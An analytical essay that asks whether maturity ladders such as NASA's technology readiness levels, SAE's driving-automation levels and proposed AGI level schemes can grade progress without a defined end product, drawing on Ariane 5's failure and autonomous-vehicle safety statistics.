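# Whether a maturity ladder can work without a defined end product

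## Maturity ladders and the targets they climb toward

A maturity ladder is a numbered series of levels that describes how far a technology, system or organisation has developed. Each level, or rung, has a condition that a candidate must meet. The top rung describes the target, which may be a finished product, a mission or a state. Engineers have used such ladders since the 1970s. More recently, AI researchers and companies have drawn up similar ladders for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and for superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans over a wide range of tasks. Definitions of both vary by author. The engineering ladders end in something an engineer can specify, such as an instrument that has flown its mission. The AI ladders state no such mission, and it is an open question how well they can still show how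 far a system has developed.

Many maturity ladders grade organisations rather than machines. Poeppelbuss, Niehaves and colleagues (2011), in *Maturity Models in Information Systems Research*, reviewed 76 articles about them. They trace the form back to older stage theories, including Maslow's hierarchy of human needs and Richard Nolan's 1970s account of the stages by which firms take up computing. The form became popular in the late 1980s with the Capability Maturity Model, a ladder for software development. They define a maturity model as a path "from an initial to a target maturity state" on which each stage is better than the one before, so the definition itself includes a target. They also report a persistent criticism that such models oversimplify and lack empirical support. Many later ladders followed the pattern of Nolan's stages although other researchers disputed the stages' empirical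 validity, so wide use is poor evidence that a ladder's stages are in the right order.

People often want a maturity ladder so they can compare things. In *Technology Readiness Levels*, a NASA white paper, Mankins (1995) writes that the purpose of NASA's ladder is to compare maturity consistently "between different types of technology", so that a manager can tell whether a new radiator or a new control algorithm is closer to use.

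Ladders also help officials decide whether to release money. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapons programme needs "Milestone B" approval before it enters engineering and manufacturing development. The official in charge must first confirm having considered, among other factors, whether the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". Until December 2024, the official had to certify that it had been. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook*, written under the older rule, explains that the department's research office used a formal readiness assessment to advise on that certification. The statute does not name the readiness levels, but its phrase is almost word for word the condition for level 6 on NASA's ladder.

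A third use of ladders is to set rules. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a ladder of "AI Safety Levels" modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the containment and deployment measures required for a model with those capabilities. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that proposed a ladder for AGI, discusses that policy. Morris and colleagues hope that their own levels will also give policymakers and regulators clear criteria, and they list prediction among the levels' purposes. Forecasters need an event to put a date on, and reaching a numbered level seems to provide one.

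### Three ladders

The oldest of the three is the technology readiness level (TRL) scale. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level version in 1974. NASA formally defined the levels in 1989 and adopted the present nine in the 1990s. At level 1, scientists have observed and reported a basic principle. At level 9, the actual system has worked in a real mission. NASA gives the example of the fuel cell that made electricity for the space shuttle, which was at level 9. If an engineer proposed a major improvement to it, the new idea would start at level 1, while the old design would stay at level 9. A level therefore belongs to a particular design for a particular use. According to *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), the agency likewise classifies maturity "with respect to a specific space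 application". Other bodies have adapted the definitions to their own products, but the general scale in *Appendix VIII*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), still ends with a product that has operated successfully in its intended environment.

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, issued its levels of driving automation in January 2014. The current text, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation, which means roughly that the system can drive wherever a human could). For each level, it specifies which part of the driving the human does, which part the automation does, and who takes over when the automation cannot continue. The feature's design determines these roles. A driver who stops watching the road while using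 Level 1 adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, and the feature remains at Level 1. If a car has features of several levels, its level at any moment is that of the feature engaged. The level records how the driving is divided, so a clumsy system and a skilful one can have the same level.

Morris and colleagues model their Levels of AGI on the SAE driving levels. They argue that the SAE levels made clear discussion of policy and progress possible for autonomous vehicles, and that a similar ladder could do the same for AGI. Their ladder is a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task, and it has six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Exceptional (Virtuoso in the original version) and Superhuman. Percentiles of skilled adults define most of these levels. Generality is how wide a range of tasks the system can do, and it is either narrow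 or general. The highest cell, superhuman and general, is artificial superintelligence. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging AGI", and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at "Superhuman Narrow AI". They call these placements approximate. Firm ones would need a standard set of test tasks, which the paper does not propose. They also think any such test would have to keep growing, because nobody can list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do.

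One of the paper's six principles is to "focus on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint", and the authors invoke the SAE levels under this principle. The SAE levels divide up one task, driving, and end where the system does all of it. The Levels of AGI keep the numbered levels and the shared vocabulary but have no single task to divide.

OpenAI drew up a shorter ladder in July 2024. *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (Axios, 2024) lists its five stages, taken from a document that Bloomberg reproduced: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which aid in invention; and organizations, which do the work of an organization. According to PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg's report, the company placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. In the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman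 (2024) asked where AGI was on the scale.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A rung number looks like a measurement, and what we can infer from it depends on the type of scale behind it. The usual classification of scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. He defined measurement very broadly, as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule. Even the numbers on football shirts qualify, though they only tell players apart. The three richer types of scale matter for ladders.

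An **ordinal** scale gives only an order. Surveys often ask people to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree with a statement. Someone who answers 6 agrees more than someone who answers 5. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 is the same increase in agreement as the step from 6 to 7.

An **interval** scale adds equal steps. In degrees Celsius, for example, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. But the zero is a convention, so ratios are meaningless. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

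A **ratio** scale, such as length, has equal steps and a zero that means "none". A two-metre table is twice as long as a one-metre table, whether you measure them in metres or in inches.

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguishes types of scale by what one can do to the numbers without spoiling their use. Values on a ratio scale can be multiplied by a positive constant, as in converting metres to inches (x′ = ax). Values on an interval scale can also have a constant added, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (x′ = ax + b). If a scale still serves its purpose after all its values are squared, it is not even an interval scale.

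The readiness levels don't meet this last requirement. They could be renumbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 81 without changing any definition, because the definitions describe states of development, not the size of the steps between them. Mankins's remarks on cost suggest that the steps are very unequal. He estimates that level 4 probably takes several times the investment of level 3, and that level 8 is typically the most expensive, with level 9 costing less. Reaching level 6 therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the money needed to reach level 9 has been spent. "Levels of AGI" similarly warns that progress from one of its levels to the next may be nonlinear.

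People often average ordinal numbers. Stevens had some sympathy with this because it often gives fruitful results, but he noted that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his classification to guide the design of statistical software, and Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval*, argues that some scales lie between two of his types. An argument about ladders needs only Stevens's point that the order of the steps doesn't establish the distances between them, and neither objection changes that.

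### Three things that "graded" can mean

Someone who says that a system "is at Level 3" may be making any of three claims. A road race shows the difference.

The first claim is that the system **passed a stated test**. A timekeeper with a course and a clock can tell whether a runner covers ten kilometres within an hour, and no other runner has to take part. Milestone B involves a similar question, whether the technology worked in a relevant environment. Officials who release money or impose rules mostly want this sort of grade because they have to decide yes or no.

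A grade can also mean that the system **ranks above another system**. This requires that both systems be developing along the same dimension, and some way to tell which is further along. An ordinal scale can express this ranking, which is often enough for buyers choosing between products.

The third claim is that the system is **a known distance from a goal**, as when the runner has three kilometres left. This requires a known finish and a unit for measuring the gap, so an ordinal scale is too weak. An interval scale is enough once the goal has a place on it. Stevens's example of time shows why. Calendar dates form an interval scale, but the period between two dates is a ratio quantity, so one wait can be twice as long as another. Forecasters usually want a grade of this third kind, because predicting an arrival date requires some idea of both the remaining distance and the speed.

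Meeting a condition, being ahead of others and being close to a goal are separate claims. A runner can finish in under an hour and still come last, or lead a race without anyone in it knowing how long the course is. People often confuse these claims when they talk about ladders, and OpenAI's 2024 report on itself is a fair example. OpenAI said it had reached the first stage, which is a claim to have met a condition, and that it was approaching the second, which is a claim about distance. But its ladder had only one-line definitions and no unit for measuring that distance.

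Of the three, distance from a goal seems to be lost if nobody specifies the target, unless something else can stand in for the goal. The other two do not mention a goal, but they may still depend on one. Choosing the conditions for a test can require knowing the target. The "relevant environment" in the American statute is relevant to the weapon that the programme is meant to deliver, and an official who did not know what the weapon was for could not say whether the trial belonged in a vacuum chamber, in a desert or at sea. Rankings have a similar difficulty. Two systems that do the same task are easy to rank by how well they do it. But when one is better at mathematics and the other at running a business, they have no overall order until someone decides how much each task counts.

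## How a mission fixes each technology readiness level

ISO's *Space systems* (2013), the international standard for the readiness levels, defines the nine levels and the terms they depend on. NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (2020) adds success criteria and worked examples. In both documents, an assessor needs to know more about the mission as the levels rise, from nothing at level 1 to a good deal at level 6 and above.

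### The nine levels

Level 1 is close to pure science. ISO's examples include Röntgen's 1895 discovery of X-rays and Kamerlingh Onnes's 1911 discovery of superconductivity, the sudden loss of electrical resistance in some materials below a certain temperature. According to ISO, no specific mission can be tied to a technology at this level, so there may be no performance requirements either. NASA accepts peer-reviewed research as evidence that a technology has reached level 1.

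At level 2, somebody proposes a use. ISO's example is again from superconductivity: a material held at its transition temperature might make a very sensitive bolometer, a detector that measures radiation by its heating effect. The proposal can be speculative, with broad requirements. Level 3 requires analysis and experiments that support the concept. At level 4, the developers build a breadboard, a crude working model, and run it in a laboratory, which need not resemble the place where the finished device will work. But NASA also expects them to document the relevant environment at this stage.

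Levels 5 and 6 require tests in the *relevant environment*, which ISO defines in two steps. The *operational environment* is the set of conditions that constrain the device from design to operation, such as radiation, dust, heat and vibration. The relevant environment is the smallest part of it that is enough to demonstrate the device's critical functions, which are the necessary functions that existing experience does not cover. An engineer therefore has to start from the intended use, work out the conditions there, and pick the ones that threaten the new parts of the design.

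The last three levels run from a prototype in the operational environment to the mission itself. For each level, NASA also lists the kind of mission that sets the requirements:

| Level | What the developers have shown | Where | Mission behind the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle | Published research | Generic class of missions |
| 2 | A concept or application | On paper | Generic class |
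| 3 | Proof of concept | Analysis or experiment | Generic class |
| 4 | A breadboard works | Laboratory | Generic class |
| 5 | A more realistic model works | Relevant environment | Generic or specific class |
| 6 | A prototype works | Relevant environment | Specific mission |
| 7 | A prototype works | Operational environment | Technology demonstration mission |
| 8 | The final system qualifies for flight | The project's verification tests | Specific mission |
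| 9 | The final system works | Actual mission | Specific mission |

### Four things the target supplies

The ladder gets four things from its target: test conditions, a pass mark, an order for the rungs and a stopping point.

The mission's effect is easiest to see in the **test conditions**. One of NASA's examples for level 5 is a space telescope with a six-metre mirror made of separate petals. The telescope has to operate at 30 kelvin (about −243 °C), so the developers tested one-metre mirrors made from several materials at that temperature. The relevant conditions also depend on the device. NASA's Goddard centre notes that if a device is so heavy and stiff that launch vibration cannot affect it, vibration is not part of its relevant environment. So there is no standard list of relevant conditions for an assessor to look up.

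A test also needs a **pass mark**. From level 4 to level 7, NASA's completion criterion is that the results agree with predictions analysts made before the test. This criterion is weak on its own, because a team could correctly predict that its engine will be too feeble for any mission. A result is good enough if it meets requirements that the developer and the customer have agreed on. At levels 4 and 5, NASA says the device must show "basic" functionality. This changes to "required" functionality from level 6, where a specific mission comes in.

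The order of the levels also depends on the target. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) describes the scale as ordered by test conditions, with each level requiring a closer match to the finished product in form, integration with other parts and surroundings. A mirror test at 30 kelvin is a step beyond a room-temperature test for the telescope above, but it would bring the developers of a desert observatory's mirror no closer to a working instrument.

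The number of levels is more a matter of convention. ECSS's *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017), a handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, compares the ISO levels with Mankins's 1995 version. According to the handbook, ISO added a new level 5 for tests of reduced-scale models, moved Mankins's levels 5 and 6 up to 6 and 7, and dropped his separate level for a prototype demonstration in space. NASA has kept that demonstration as level 7, although most of its technologies skip it and go from 6 to 8. Level 6 can therefore stand for different achievements in Europe and the United States, but both ladders lead to flight.

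Some evidence suggests that the order of the levels is useful. GAO reprints a 1999 comparison of cost growth in four products and the levels of their key technologies when development began. The Comanche helicopter started with technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101 percent. An anti-armour munition started with technologies at levels 2 and 3, and its cost grew by 88 percent. A Hughes satellite with a level 6 solar array and a Jaguar car with two level 8 features had no cost growth. This is suggestive, but four products are a very small sample. The two that overran were also weapons, while the other two were commercial products, and GAO says that changes in scope and funding contributed to the Comanche's troubles.

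The mission also determines where the scale ends. Level 9 is the top because the mission has taken place by then, and NASA's evidence for it is the record of the results. ISO adds that the makers must be able to produce the device again by a reproducible process, so a device that met its requirements by luck does not count as mature. Knowing the end point also lets managers set sensible thresholds for earlier stages. NASA recommends reaching level 6 before a project's preliminary design review, on the grounds that the remaining risk is then roughly that of any new design built by standard engineering practice.

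### When proven hardware gets a new mission

According to the guides, a new mission can change a device's level even if the device itself has not changed. In NASA's example, a technology that has worked in low Earth orbit is at level 9 for a mission to observe the Earth, but may be at level 4 for a mission to land on Venus. Under ISO's rule, a device may lose its level when it goes into a different system, unless someone can show that the new system's environment and interfaces are no more demanding than the old system's.

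Under ECSS guidance, a device that has reached levels 7 to 9 keeps its level if the new operational environment is the same or milder. If the operational environment goes beyond what the earlier assessment covered, but the relevant part of it is no harsher, the device falls to level 5 or 6. If the relevant part also goes beyond that assessment, the device is at level 4 at most.

ECSS also sorts reused products by what has changed since they qualified. An unmodified product from the same maker keeps its level if its original qualification tests were at least as severe as the new project's. If those tests were milder or different, it goes to level 6. A product with design changes has no level until someone reassesses it. The two sets of guidelines can conflict when an unmodified product moves to a much harsher environment. This set puts it at level 6 and the other no higher than level 4, so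 the assessor still has to use judgment.

GAO deals with the same problem earlier in the process, when a programme decides which of its technologies need assessing. A technology that the system depends on needs an assessment if it is new or if the programme will use it in a new way.

These falls make sense if a level summarises evidence about a device rather than measuring a physical property of it, such as mass. The record from low Earth orbit is as good as it ever was, but it contains no information about how the device would perform on the surface of Venus.

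### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, shows that a technology's success on an earlier rocket can be a very poor guide to its performance on a new one. The rocket lost its guidance about 30 seconds after lift-off, then broke up and exploded moments later. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4.

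The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit whose gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's computer converts these measurements into angles and velocities, then sends them to the main computer, which steers the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

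One routine in the software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4, the engineers let it run until about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart the countdown quickly without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need this option, but the project kept the routine to keep the software the same on both rockets.

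The routine calculated horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. The error shut down the computer in the standby unit. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way. The main computer interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

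The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might overflow and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right about horizontal bias on Ariane 4, because the older rocket's path over the first 40 seconds kept the value within the limit.

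Nobody checked whether this was still true on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The supplier tested the unit under environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but no one tested it with the Ariane 5 countdown and flight path. They could have done this on the ground by feeding the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotations. According to Lions, such a test would have exposed the fault.

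The project had a second opportunity to find the fault in its many simulations of the complete flight. Its engineers first planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they regarded the units as already fully qualified. Lions accepts that their reasons were technically valid, but sees "a definite risk" in treating equipment as validated because it had flown on Ariane 4. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory of flight 501 and reproduced the failure.

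An unprotected conversion is arguably a fault on any rocket, whatever its mission. Lions also criticises the rule that any software error should shut the processor down. The rule came from a habit of planning for random hardware failures, where a backup helps. The backup could not help here because both units ran the same software and met the same error. These are real causes, and better programming might have saved the flight. But the same code flew on Ariane 4 without a failure of this kind, and the fault became fatal only on the new trajectory.

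The ISO standard did not exist in 1996, and the Lions report does not discuss readiness levels. In terms of those levels, the unit had the flight record of a level 9 device on Ariane 4. To keep that level on Ariane 5 under ISO's rule, an assessor would have had to show that the new conditions were no more demanding, and the trajectory would have ruled this out. Ariane 5 had a definite mission and a predictable flight path, but the people who wrote the unit's requirements left out the trajectory, so an assessor who relied on the specification would not have found it there. The board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

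### Levels without a single mission

Not every readiness level is tied to one particular mission. At levels 1 and 2, ECSS does not expect a formal assessment. NASA's questions for these levels include what the possible applications are and what performance they would need, but NASA accepts that the details may not exist yet and asks only for the assumptions.

The lowest levels are easy to reach. ISO's third example of level 1 is the 2010 discovery of a giant virus that infects single-celled sea creatures, and the example includes no use for the virus. A great many published discoveries would meet that standard. Levels 1 and 2 are probably the easiest part of the scale to copy for a ladder with no product, but they are also the least useful for judging how close a technology is to working.

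Higher up the ladder, a family of missions can often replace a single one. ISO allows the requirements at low levels to cover several missions, and developers narrow them down later. The guides differ on when they must do so. ECSS requires a specific mission environment from level 5, while NASA allows a class of missions at level 5 and requires a specific mission from level 6.

One example is NASA's terrain relative navigation, which lets a spacecraft find its position during landing by comparing camera images with a map. It began at level 1 in 1989, in a study for a Mars sample-return mission. By level 2, in 2004, its developers were describing its benefits for many bodies in the solar system. Work for levels 3 and 4 concentrated on Mars again and included data from a rocket flight that imitated a Mars landing. In 2013 a prototype reached level 5 by meeting the processing times that a Mars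 landing requires. The developers reached level 6 with helicopter flights in 2015, and by then they had a design for a particular spacecraft, Mars 2020. Mars 2020 used the technique to land in 2021, although the 1989 study had been for a different mission.

For most of those years, the tests depended on the general problem of landing on Mars, so the choice of spacecraft could wait. The grading was not perfectly strict, though. NASA dates level 7 to 2015, when the prototype guided a small rocket to two precise landings on Earth, but its own definition of that level requires the actual operational environment, which for this technique is Mars.

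Software can reach a higher level than other technology before it has a specific mission. ECSS has separate guidance for "building blocks", pieces of software such as a real-time operating system that developers intend to reuse on a range of missions. A building block can reach level 6 without a particular mission, but its requirements must trace back to one at level 7. The developers have to define the range formally at level 5, including how the software may vary within it, and they have to validate the software against the requirements of the whole range. ECSS calls this range the "domain of applicability", and it serves much the same purpose as the stated roads and weather for a driving feature. It can be far wider than one mission, as long as its limits are clear enough for a tester to tell which cases fall inside them.

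## What driving Level 5 specifies, and whether it can be tested

Every driving feature from SAE's Level 1 to Level 4 has a stated set of roads, speeds and weather, much as developers define a range of missions for reusable spacecraft software. SAE defines Level 5's range by what a human driver could do, without such a list.

### The driving task

SAE calls the job the *dynamic driving task*. It covers what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave, so the owner of a Level 5 car would still have to give it a destination.

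The *fallback* is a separate job that begins when the automation cannot continue, either because something has broken or because the car is leaving the conditions it was designed for. Someone or something then has to keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

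The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work. It can be very narrow. SAE describes a truck that collects parts from a sea port and takes them by a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in the daytime. SAE sorts features by who does each job and by whether the ODD has limits:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
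|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column. At both levels the system does all the driving and the people in the car are passengers.

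### What "all conditions" means

A one-page chart from SAE International (2021) summarises Level 5 as a feature that "can drive the vehicle under all conditions". No vehicle could literally do this, and the full standard requires less. It defines Level 5 as "sustained and unconditional" performance of the whole driving task and the fallback. A note explains that "unconditional" means the system must be able to drive anywhere on the roads of its region of the world, in all road conditions in which a typically skilled human driver could reasonably operate a conventional vehicle. The designers may not restrict it by weather, time of day or place. But a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice may stop a Level 5 car, as it would stop a person, and the car would then pull over and wait.

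SAE makes another exception for law and business. A car that can drive on every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if its maker blocks it from crossing into Canada for legal reasons, because the limit does not come from the technology.

Level 5 is therefore defined by a human reference as well as by a task. The human reference sets the range of roads and weather the car must handle, but not how well it must drive in those conditions. The definition does not require a Level 5 car to crash less often than a typically skilled driver, whereas the AI ladders based on human percentiles use people to set how well a system must perform.

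The reference is also a little vague, because SAE does not define "typically skilled" or "reasonably". Drivers in Norway and Florida might well disagree about whether a road covered in packed snow is manageable. The phrase about the car's region of the world probably helps, since it suggests a comparison with local drivers. Still, for most combinations of road and weather, people would agree on whether an ordinary driver could cope.

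### A level records the designer's intention

The standard contains no test for Level 5 or any other level. SAE writes that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because nobody can practically specify a complete set of tests to determine a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing. Users can learn from the level how the manufacturer intends them and the system to share the driving.

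A driving feature can have its final level before there is any evidence about how well it works, whereas a technology moves up NASA's readiness levels as evidence accumulates. If a company intends a prototype to be a Level 4 feature, it is at Level 4 from its first test drive, even with an employee at the wheel who is ready to intervene. A Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 if it comes to a road it cannot handle.

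Outsiders can still dispute a level. SAE accepts that someone may deny that a feature is at Level 4 because it occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the US Department of Transportation made manufacturers responsible for determining the level in 2016, and the road safety agency NHTSA would review their choices and tell them if it disagreed. Such a review can catch a label that does not fit the design, but an SAE level is still closer to a product description than to a grade for passing a stated test.

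Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, opens his *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) by complaining that people too often misdescribe the standard, even though other standards and government regulations refer to it. One common misreading is that a level is a safety rating. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), Koopman argues that a vehicle that met only the minimum requirements for Level 2 or Level 3 would be unlikely to be safe. For example, a manufacturer can call a feature Level 2 even if drivers can switch it on where it was never meant to work. SAE itself writes that the levels imply no judgment about a system's performance.

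### Whether the numbers form an order

SAE also describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", which would make the numbers only labels. According to SAE, Level 4 is not necessarily better or more sophisticated than Level 3, or due to arrive later. It gives the example of airport shuttles, which have operated at Level 4 on enclosed courses for decades because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 feature for open roads, with mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build.

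This happens because the levels combine two independent things: how driving is divided between the human and the system, and the conditions in which that division applies, called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE acknowledges that it combined them for simplicity. A feature at any level from 1 to 4 can have a narrow or a wide ODD, so an accurate description has to give both the level and the ODD, as in "Level 4, at low speed, in designated urban centres".

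A single SAE level can cover cars with very different abilities. Under the current standard, a car that follows one motorway and a car that makes its own turns across a city can both be at Level 2. Carmakers use the label "Level 2+", which SAE's rules do not allow, for features that do more than keep a car in its lane at a set speed, while the driver remains responsible for safety. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposes defining Level 2+ as a Level 2 feature that can also turn at an intersection or use an interchange. He wants regulators to treat it like Level 3, because drivers stop paying attention when a car drives itself almost perfectly.

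Koopman adds that the levels "were never intended to be a deployment path". In 2022 he had criticised carmakers for describing their plans as a climb from Level 2 to Level 3 to Level 4.

SAE's word "nominal" still seems too strong. From each level in the table to the next, the system keeps the jobs it already had, and it gains more as the levels rise. SAE itself writes that it described the distinctions to provide "a step-wise progression through the levels". Levels 0 to 4 are ordered by how much of the driving the system does, so they form a limited ordinal scale. A buyer can infer from it who has to watch the road, but not which car is harder to build or safer to ride in.

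### The failure-free-miles calculation

A regulator might want evidence of performance as well as a statement of intent. As a claim about performance, Level 5 covers every road and every condition that a typical driver could manage. A single failure on a manageable road would refute that claim. Testing can't prove it, because any number of successful trips would only put an upper limit on how often the system fails.

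In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock examined how much driving it would take to show that autonomous vehicles are reliable. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an Engineering.com article, they found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence.

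The figure follows from a short calculation. Let F be the probability of a death in one mile, here 1.09 divided by 100 million, or 0.0000000109. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. The test should be long enough that a system as dangerous as the benchmark would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

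n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996, and for a very small F the logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F. So n is about 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

A good system could easily fail this test. By the same arithmetic, a car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 percent chance. The trial can continue after one death, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

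Passing would also show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Richard Young's *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND estimated it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 percent improvement. Young objects that this estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. He proposes a method from epidemiology for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. His objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, because the calculation above does not use a Gaussian distribution.

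The calculation also assumes the same risk on every mile, which is a more serious limitation for Level 5. The result applies to Level 5's whole range only if the miles are a fair sample of that range. A fleet that never drove over a snowy pass, for example, would provide no evidence about its safety there. Even a fair sample would include few miles in rare conditions. If one mile in a million crosses a mountain pass at night in fresh snow, 275 million miles would include about 275 such miles. If no one died in those 275 miles, the death rate in those conditions could still be as high as one every 92 miles, at the same level of confidence.

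The calculation also counts only deaths, so a car that parked safely when it began to snow might pass, although Level 5 requires it to keep driving wherever an ordinary driver could.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety. They estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles, which made it impossible to finish before selling the cars to the public.

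### Driverless services in bounded areas

Ten years later, one fleet has driven almost that far. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Quartz (2026) reported more than 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter, a pace at which 275 million miles takes about a year and a half. But the cars were already serving the public when they drove these miles, so the miles do not solve the problem of proving safety before release. Waymo treats the crash data as a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether its system is ready.

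Waymo estimates that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Based on its figures, that works out to about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo estimates an 82 percent reduction in crashes with any injury. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

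Waymo did these calculations itself, but they start from crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the list so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. The human crash rate is less certain because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the figure for all injuries, but not in the figure for serious ones. If police records miss some serious crashes, correcting for them would raise the human rate and make Waymo's cars look even better.

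Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it addresses a different question, and its mileage is close to 275 million only by coincidence. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a good estimate of how much a fleet has reduced them. The 58 expected crashes with serious injury or death are a much better basis for estimating a reduction.

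The same caution applies to single cities. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. In Los Angeles the benchmark predicts about ten, so zero is impressive. In Atlanta, where the cars had driven only 8.6 million miles, the benchmark predicts about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had roughly a 15 percent chance of having no serious crashes there.

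The benchmarks also exclude freeways, and Quartz reports analysts' caveat that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The data are strong evidence that the cars have far fewer serious crashes than people do on the surface streets of these cities, but weak evidence about how they would perform on an unmapped village road in winter. Waymo's service is at Level 4, which doesn't require it to handle such a road. At Level 4 the ODD specifies which roads and weather a tester should sample, and Waymo's miles come from the roads where its customers ride.

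### What an untestable top level does for the others

The definitions of the lower levels do not depend on Level 5. SAE adapted its ladder from one that the German Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013, and added full automation as a sixth level. The division of the driving task mostly determines the order of the lower levels, and a feature's ODD determines the conditions for testing it. The pass mark has to come from outside the standard, for instance from human crash rates. Of the four things that a space mission supplies to the readiness levels, Level 5 by itself supplies only the stopping point.

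The definition of Level 5 does help people describe the lower levels accurately. SAE uses it to explain why a slow vehicle confined to one city centre is not "fully automated". The distinction matters in practice because, for someone who cannot drive, only a Level 5 vehicle would meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for a driver. Since Level 5 is the only level of automation without a limited ODD, a company that claims any other level should also state the limits of its ODD, which make the claim much easier to test.

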